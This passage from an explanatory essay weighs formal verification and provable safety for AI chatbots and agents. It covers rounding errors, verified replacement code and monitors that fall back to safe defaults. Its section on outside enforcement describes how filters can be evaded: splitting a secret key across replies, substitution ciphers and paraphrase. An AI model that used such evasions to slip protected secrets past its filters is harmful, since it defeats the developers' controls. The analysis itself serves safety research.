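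One of his arguments affects both claims. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether it runs the model covered by the proof. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to arguing that a system is safe enough, also requires evidence that the verified model matches the implemented system. Inspectors could compare the model's weights and software with those in the proof, but they would need access from the company and would have to keep checking.

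In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds points out that the arithmetic in a proof can differ from the arithmetic in the running model. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. In a common number format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. A proof that treats these numbers as exact may therefore not hold for the running model. A verifier can allow for rounding by adding a margin to its bounds, so rounding is a reason to build better verifiers but does not make proof impossible.

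### Designing systems for proof

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safety paper, argues that a complex system without a proof is probably unsafe, because powerful AI systems will find and exploit its weaknesses. He also replied to Dickson that engineers can design systems so that a proof is feasible, and do not have to verify whatever software already exists. No program can verify all possible software, but that does not prevent someone from writing a program together with its proof.

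This answers the argument that proof is impossible in general, but it leaves open whether a capable chatbot can be built in this way. Omohundro described his focus as protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, using software without security holes and hardware that does not leak secrets. Those goals are narrower than proving how an AI model will behave.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark, another co-author, described one way to replace a network. An automated procedure analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers, then produced Python code that did the same. His team translated the code into Dafny, a language for writing programs with proofs, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. A company that uses the code instead of the network does not need to prove that the two are equivalent.

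Tegmark calls this a toy example and says his group is extending the method to more tasks. Addition is unusually favourable because a short formula defines the right answer for every input, whereas no comparable formula defines a good reply to an arbitrary question. Caution is also warranted because patternless deviations weakened the shorter proofs by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, and a chat model may contain much more that cannot be described compactly.

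So the design argument supports small verified components more strongly than it supports a verified general assistant. For the assistant, someone would first have to show that human-verifiable code can do the same work.

### Enforcing a rule outside the model

The short program that blocks every reply containing "purple" enforces that rule itself, so nobody has to prove that the model follows it. Suppose a company uses a similar program to stop its chatbot from revealing a 40-character access key. If the chatbot displays text while the model is still writing, most of the key may be on the screen before the program recognises it, so the program has to hold back any text that could be the start of the key. A user could also ask for the first half of the key in one reply and the second half in the next. Neither reply contains the whole key, so the program would allow both.

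Encodings are harder to block. Substitution ciphers, which replace each letter of the alphabet with a fixed substitute, can turn "purple" into about 7.9 million different strings. If the program blocked all of them, it would reject harmless sentences containing the word "gauged", which has the same pattern of repeated letters. The user could still choose a different kind of code. A model that cannot write "purple" can also paraphrase it as "the colour of a ripe aubergine".

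To block a meaning instead of a string, the developer needs a program that recognises the meaning, usually another neural network. The developer then faces the problem of defining harm again, and the second network makes mistakes of its own. Ball and colleagues' result on fast filters is another reason not to expect complete protection from this approach.

Newcomb and Ochoa's review describes systems in which outside enforcement works better. In one, a neural network proposes flight plans to avoid collisions, and a monitor switches to a safe backup if a proposal breaks the rules. The researchers proved properties of the code that decides when to switch. In another, a guard replaces a learning system's unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one. Chatbots can refuse as a simple backup, but they lack an exact rule for when to do so. The chatbot monitor in the review checks whether a conversation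 follows a set protocol, and it relies on a language-understanding component to classify the user's messages. If that component misclassifies a message, the monitor's input is wrong even though its rule is correct.

Exact rules are easier to write when a language model controls software tools, because a payment or a file deletion has a fixed format. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) proposes using formal methods to set "guaranteed boundaries" around such agents, whose behaviour is not fully predictable. For example, an email tool could accept only addresses on an approved list. No prompt could then make the agent send a message to anyone else through that tool, although a prompt might still make it send a confidential file to someone on the list.
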